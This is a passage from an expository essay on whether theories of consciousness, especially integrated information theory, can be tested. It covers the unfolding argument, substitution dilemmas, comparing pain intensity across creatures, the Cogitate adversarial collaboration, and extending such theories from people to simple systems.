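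To avoid depending on one theory, Chandaria and colleagues look for indicators of consciousness at five levels: behaviour, computation, causal structure, the organism, and the organism in its environment. They weight each level by how likely they think it is to be the one that matters. When they applied the method to current language models, the probability of consciousness ranged from below 1% to roughly 80%, depending on the weights and how they read the evidence. They warn that these figures only illustrate how sensitive the result is to assumptions. The method makes disagreements clearer, but choosing the weights still requires judgment.

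### Unfolding a loop

Even a system with every human ability might not help us choose between theories of consciousness. According to some theories, including integrated information theory and recurrent processing theory, consciousness requires feedback, but a network without feedback can produce the same outputs as one with feedback.

For example, the two lamps that copy each other form a loop, because A affects B and B affects A. To unfold the loop over three time steps, we replace the two lamps with a chain of four pairs. After the first pair, each lamp copies the opposite lamp in the pair before it, and no signal travels back. The table shows what happens when A starts on and B starts off.

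| Step | Loop (the same two lamps throughout) | Chain (a new pair at each step) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A on, B off | A₀ on, B₀ off |
| 1 | A off, B on | A₁ off, B₁ on |
| 2 | A on, B off | A₂ on, B₂ off |
| 3 | A off, B on | A₃ off, B₃ on |

The two systems also match for the other three starting positions, since both swap the states of A and B three times. Someone who sets the first pair and looks only at the result after three steps can't tell which system she is using. But the loop has a φₛ of 2 ibits, while the chain's is zero.

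The chain needs eight lamps where the loop needs two, and it works for only three steps. To match the loop for a thousand steps, it would need 2,002 lamps. Tononi and Koch say a feed-forward network that matched a human brain this way for a limited time would be a "perfect" zombie. *Integrated Information Theory and Isomorphic Feed-Forward Philosophical Zombies* (2019), however, describes a way to build some feed-forward systems that are no larger than the systems they replace.

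### The unfolding argument

Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019), in *The Unfolding Argument*, use this kind of equivalence against every theory that identifies consciousness with a particular causal structure. Their argument is roughly this:

1. Researchers test theories of consciousness with physical measurements, and rely on reports to tell them what someone is experiencing.
2. For any network with feedback, there is a feed-forward network that gives the same outputs for the same inputs, and the reverse is also true.
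3. No experiment can distinguish two such networks without looking inside them.
4. We can't assume in advance that something inside a network is a sign of consciousness, because theories are supposed to tell us which internal features matter.
5. So a theory that says one network is conscious and the other isn't is either false or untestable.

In one thought experiment, a surgeon replaces the parts of a woman's brain that process sound with a feed-forward implant. The implant sends the rest of her brain exactly the signals it would have received before. She still enjoys the sound of rain and gives the same answers in every hearing test. A theory that requires feedback for conscious hearing implies that she no longer consciously hears anything, but nothing she says or does could show that this is true.

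The argument also works in the other direction. One could insert a device with an enormous Φ, such as one of Aaronson's machines, into a feed-forward network that does some task. The device scrambles the signals, but a second feed-forward network can unscramble them. The resulting system does the same task as the original network but has an enormous Φ. In the same way, Doerig and colleagues describe a system that reports seeing a cat when, according to integrated information theory, it is experiencing the smell of ham.

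Two heat-avoiding robots could pull away from heat in exactly the same way even if one had a high Φ and the other had a Φ of zero. Experiments on behaviour therefore can't show whether a simple system with a high Φ has rich experience.

Doerig and colleagues think that the unfolding argument doesn't apply to functionalist theories. A feed-forward network can broadcast information by copying it from layer to layer and letting other parts of the network read any layer, so unfolding a global workspace needn't remove its ability to broadcast.

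But a functionalist who cares about how a system produces its behaviour has a similar problem. A creature might have 20 senses, each either on or off, and behave according to their states at three successive moments. A table with 2⁶⁰ entries, about a billion billion, could list the creature's response to every possible sequence. A machine that looked up its responses in this table would behave just like the creature without comparing or weighing anything. Most functionalists would say the machine lacks the creature's mental states, but they can't show this from its behaviour. *On the utility of toy models* asks what behaviour could ever show that such a table contains a global workspace.

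### A problem for theories in general

Kleiner and Hoel turn the unfolding argument into a dilemma for nearly all theories of consciousness. A test of a theory compares the experience the theory predicts from data about the inside of a system, such as a brain scan, with the experience researchers infer from the system's reports. If the two don't match, either the theory or the inference is wrong.

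They define a substitution as replacing one system with another that gives the same reports but for which the theory makes an incompatible prediction. Unfolding is one example. The next table shows a substitution for a theory that requires feedback.

| | A woman's brain | Its substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Report | "I see red" | "I see red" |
| Experience inferred from the report | Red | Red |
| Internal data | Feedback | No feedback |
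| Experience predicted by the theory | Red | None |

The theory passes the test when applied to the woman but fails when applied to the substitute. Kleiner and Hoel prove that if the internal data can vary independently of the reports, a substitution of this kind exists for every possible report. So either the theory is false or inferring experience from reports never works. Beyond this independence, they assume only that the theory makes at least two incompatible predictions. Where the independence holds, the result therefore applies to global workspace theory as much as to integrated information theory.

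A theory can avoid this by making its predictions depend entirely on what a system can report. For example, it might claim that people experience exactly what they can report. But then its predictions always match their reports, so no experiment could count against it. Kleiner and Hoel conclude that such theories are untestable unless they are already false.

Ganesh (2020), in *C-Wars*, replies that substitutions don't exist for a broad class of functionalist theories. *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* (2025) answers this kind of criticism by arguing that if a theory's prediction changes when, and only when, a system's outputs do, the theory avoids substitutions but is untestable.

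Other sciences usually avoid this problem because they can measure things in two independent ways. To test a theory of how temperature depends on the motion of molecules, we can measure their motion and then use a thermometer. In the study of consciousness, the brain's physical state determines both the brain scan and the person's report, so we have no independent measure of experience.

Kleiner and Hoel suggest looking for theories whose predictions depend partly, but not completely, on reports, but they knew of none. They also mention theories in which experience changes what happens in the brain in ways that the brain's physical state alone doesn't explain. Researchers could look for those changes, but few scientists expect to find any.

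### Relying on our own experience

Supporters of integrated information theory hold that a report's value as evidence depends on what produces it. According to *On the utility of toy models*, we can test a theory of consciousness only through our own experience, in healthy adults who can report it. A person who says that she sees red knows from her own experience that she is seeing something. Nobody has a similar reason to trust a feed-forward substitute, so its report can't refute the theory.

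A related reply rejects the fourth premise of the unfolding argument. Once researchers have linked a feature of brain activity to experience in people, they may be able to use it as evidence in other cases. Doctors do something like this when they use magnetic pulses and PCI to look for consciousness in patients who can't respond. This is reasonable for patients, who have human brains, but a feed-forward substitute differs from a person in the very feature the theories disagree about.

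Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022), in *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument*, object that integrated information theory gives us no reason to trust reports of experience. If a system with any experience or none could produce the same words, then a person's experience doesn't explain what she says about it. But the theory starts from such reports, so Herzog and colleagues conclude that accepting it means giving up its basis.

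This objection probably goes too far, because the possibility of false reports doesn't make ordinary people's reports false. But we still need a way to tell true reports from false ones. Each of us may have one in our own case, and other people's similarity to us gives us good reason to trust their reports. Neither self-knowledge nor similarity helps us assess a lattice of logic gates, which makes no reports and isn't similar to us.

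The unfolding argument shows that we can't confirm what a theory based on causal structure implies about a simple system by testing that system's behaviour. It doesn't show that such theories are unscientific, because they can still make predictions about people, and those predictions can fail.

### The same choices, a hundred times the feeling

Even if we are certain that two creatures both feel pain, the intensity of their pain raises a further problem. We can learn a lot from a creature's choices about how its own feelings compare with each other. If those choices are consistent enough, we can give each outcome a number, which economists call a utility, so that the creature always prefers the option with the higher average utility.

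A creature's choices don't fix its utilities completely. If a set of utilities *u* fits the choices, then so does *a* × *u* + *b*, for any positive number *a* and any number *b*. Utilities therefore form only an interval scale, with an arbitrary zero and unit. We might fix the zero by finding a state that the creature neither seeks nor avoids, but the unit would still be arbitrary.

Suppose that two creatures have the following feelings, measured on a scale that is the same for both.

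| Outcome | Creature with faint feelings | Creature with strong feelings |
|---|---|---|
| Drop of sugar | 2 | 200 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Touching a warm wire | −1 | −100 |
| Touching a hot wire | −10 | −1,000 |

Each creature must choose between touching the warm wire and taking a gamble in which it may have to touch the hot one. Touching the warm wire is worth −1 to the first creature and −100 to the second. If the chance of the hot wire is 5%, the gamble is worth −0.5 to the first and −50 to the second, so both take it. If the chance is 20%, the gamble is worth −2 and −200, so both refuse it. Both creatures switch from taking the gamble to refusing it at 10%.

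Adding more options doesn't help. Both creatures will touch the warm wire to get a drop of sugar, and neither will touch the hot wire for one. All of the second creature's feelings are a hundred times stronger, so both creatures make the same choices, and no experiment on choices could tell them apart.

A strict functionalist would say that the example describes one pattern of feeling with two sets of numbers. That would solve the problem, but someone who wanted to know which creature was suffering more might feel that this answer only renames the problem.

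### Looking for a shared reference

We can compare pains between people by assuming that some experience is about equally bad for everyone. Suppose a stubbed toe hurts Anna and Ben equally. If Anna would accept up to ten stubbed toes to avoid a migraine and Ben would accept only two, then Anna's migraines are five times as bad as Ben's, provided pains add up in a simple way. The assumption about the toe is plausible because Anna and Ben have similar nerves and brains, though it could be wrong.

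A shared reference is much harder to find for a person and a worm. We could assume that the worst pain each can feel is equally bad, or that the faintest pain is. Suppose the worm has only one level of pain, while the person has fifteen equally spaced levels, the faintest being one step above no pain.

| Pain assumed to be equal | Worm's worst pain compared with the person's |
|---|---|
| The worst that each can feel | The same |
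| The faintest that each can feel | One fifteenth |

The two assumptions give very different answers because each already includes a view about whether simpler animals have narrower ranges of pain, so neither can help us find out whether its view is true.

Another proposal uses the strength of signals in the nervous system as the reference. As with gamma activity, we would have to assume that a signal of a given strength feels equally bad in a worm and a person. If a weaker signal feels just as bad to a worm, we would underestimate its pain.

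We probably can't get a common unit of pain just by observing behaviour or measuring signals more accurately. We would need a well-supported theory of what makes a pain intense, but only people can tell us how intense their pain feels.

### Silent cortex and disabled cortex

The most useful experiments on people would separate two things that normally occur together. Integrated information theory allows a test that would separate experience from neural activity, because the theory claims that a silent neuron's ability to fire can affect experience. If only activity matters, that ability should make no difference.

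Suppose a woman is sitting in a dark room, and a patch of her visual cortex responds to light in the upper left of her visual field. The table shows, in simplified form, what the two views imply about her experience of that part of the field.

| State of the patch | Integrated information theory | Only activity matters |
|---|---|---|
| Silent but able to fire | She experiences a dark region | Whatever she experiences without activity there |
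| Disabled, so unable to fire | That region is missing from her experience | The same as when the patch is silent but able to fire |

A missing region is different from a dark one. We don't experience darkness behind our heads, because our view simply doesn't include that area.

*On the utility of toy models* reports that in 2025 researchers were still evaluating the prediction about silent neurons. It also describes a related prediction that changing the connections between neurons should change a person's experience even if the neurons' activity stays the same.

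The prediction is hard to test cleanly because the woman still has to report her experience. If the patch sends out no signals in either condition, the rest of her brain receives the same signals and she will give the same answer. If her answers differ, something else in her brain must differ too. For example, the intact patch might respond briefly when she tries to attend to it, and someone who thinks only activity matters could attribute the different answers to that response. Kleiner and Hoel say more generally that interventions such as magnetic stimulation could probably change the internal data a theory uses without changing a person's reports.

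Even an imperfect experiment could be informative. If disabling the patch greatly changed people's descriptions but hardly changed their brain activity, integrated information theory would explain this more naturally than its rivals. If careful experiments found no difference, supporters would have to explain why something so basic to the theory has no detectable effect on what people say. They would also have less reason to think that a lattice in which nothing happens could have rich experience.

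### Adversarial collaborations

Researchers usually test their own theory in ways that favour it, and then interpret the results to fit the theory. In an adversarial collaboration, supporters of rival theories agree on the experiments beforehand and write down which results would count against each theory.

The largest of these so far compared integrated information theory with global workspace theory. The Cogitate Consortium, which published the main results in *Nature* in 2025, showed 256 people pictures of faces, objects and letters for different lengths of time. It recorded their brain activity by measuring blood flow and magnetic fields and, in some patients, by using electrodes inside the skull.

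Neither theory had all of its predictions confirmed. Some areas at the back of the brain stayed active for as long as the picture was visible, as supporters of integrated information theory had predicted. But the team didn't find the lasting synchronisation between areas at the back of the brain that those supporters had also predicted. Supporters of global workspace theory had expected a burst of activity at the front of the brain both when a picture appeared and when it disappeared. The second burst was mostly missing, and the front of the brain carried information about only some features of the pictures.

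These results concern where and when brain activity occurs as people see something. They don't test whether Φ is the amount of consciousness, because nobody can calculate Φ for a human brain. *On the utility of toy models* mentions a distinction between "weak" integrated information theory, which looks for signs of integration that go with consciousness in people, and "strong" integrated information theory, which identifies experience with causal structure in every system. Even complete success in the collaboration would mainly have supported the weak version, while the claim that a lattice has rich experience depends on the strong version.

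### From people to simple systems

If we could test theories of experience only on people, we would still have to decide how far beyond people to apply the most successful one. Kleiner and Hoel object to relying on human evidence alone because this would treat the behaviour of other animals as irrelevant to whether a theory is right. If a theory implied that an octopus felt no pain, we would have to accept this even if the octopus behaved exactly as if it were in agony, which would be unreasonable. But this objection applies to animals that do a lot, and the animals whose experience is hardest to judge do very little.

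Supporters of integrated information theory reply that scientists often extend a theory to things they can't observe if it explains what they can observe better than its rivals. This is sound in principle. Astronomers, for example, have good reason to think gravity works in distant galaxies. But they have seen gravity act on objects of very different sizes, while consciousness researchers can test their theories only on brains that are much alike.

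A theory could correctly predict which people are conscious and still be wrong about a worm. Similarly, someone who had studied water only between 10 and 90 degrees could predict its volume at 50 degrees very accurately but would not know that it expands when it freezes.

The risk is greater because many properties occur together in a conscious human brain. An awake person's brain probably has a high Φ, broadcasts information, monitors itself and controls a living body. Doerig and colleagues suggest that brains have a lot of feedback because it lets them fit more processing into a small skull, not because consciousness consists of feedback. If so, measures of integration could detect consciousness very well in people but provide no evidence about whether a lattice is conscious, since a lattice has the integration without the other properties.

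We can extend a theory further when experiments have separated integration, broadcasting and self-monitoring. If people's experience changed whenever their brains became less integrated, even when broadcasting and self-monitoring stayed the same, we would have better reason to think that integration matters independently of the other two. But that wouldn't show that integration is enough for experience, just as a fire needs oxygen but also needs fuel.

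Extending a theory in small steps is also safer. A result from adults gives fairly good evidence about a ten-year-old and some evidence about a monkey, whose brain has most of the same parts. It gives weaker evidence about a bee, whose brain may do similar things with different parts, and hardly any about a system of six logic gates.

A similar approach could eventually help with intensity. Suppose people's pain ratings followed activity in one small circuit, even when a drug disrupted their planning and attention. We would then have some reason to look for a similar circuit in simpler animals and to take seriously the possibility that they feel severe pain. If the ratings depended instead on how much of the cortex the pain signal reached, pain in a very small brain would more likely be faint.
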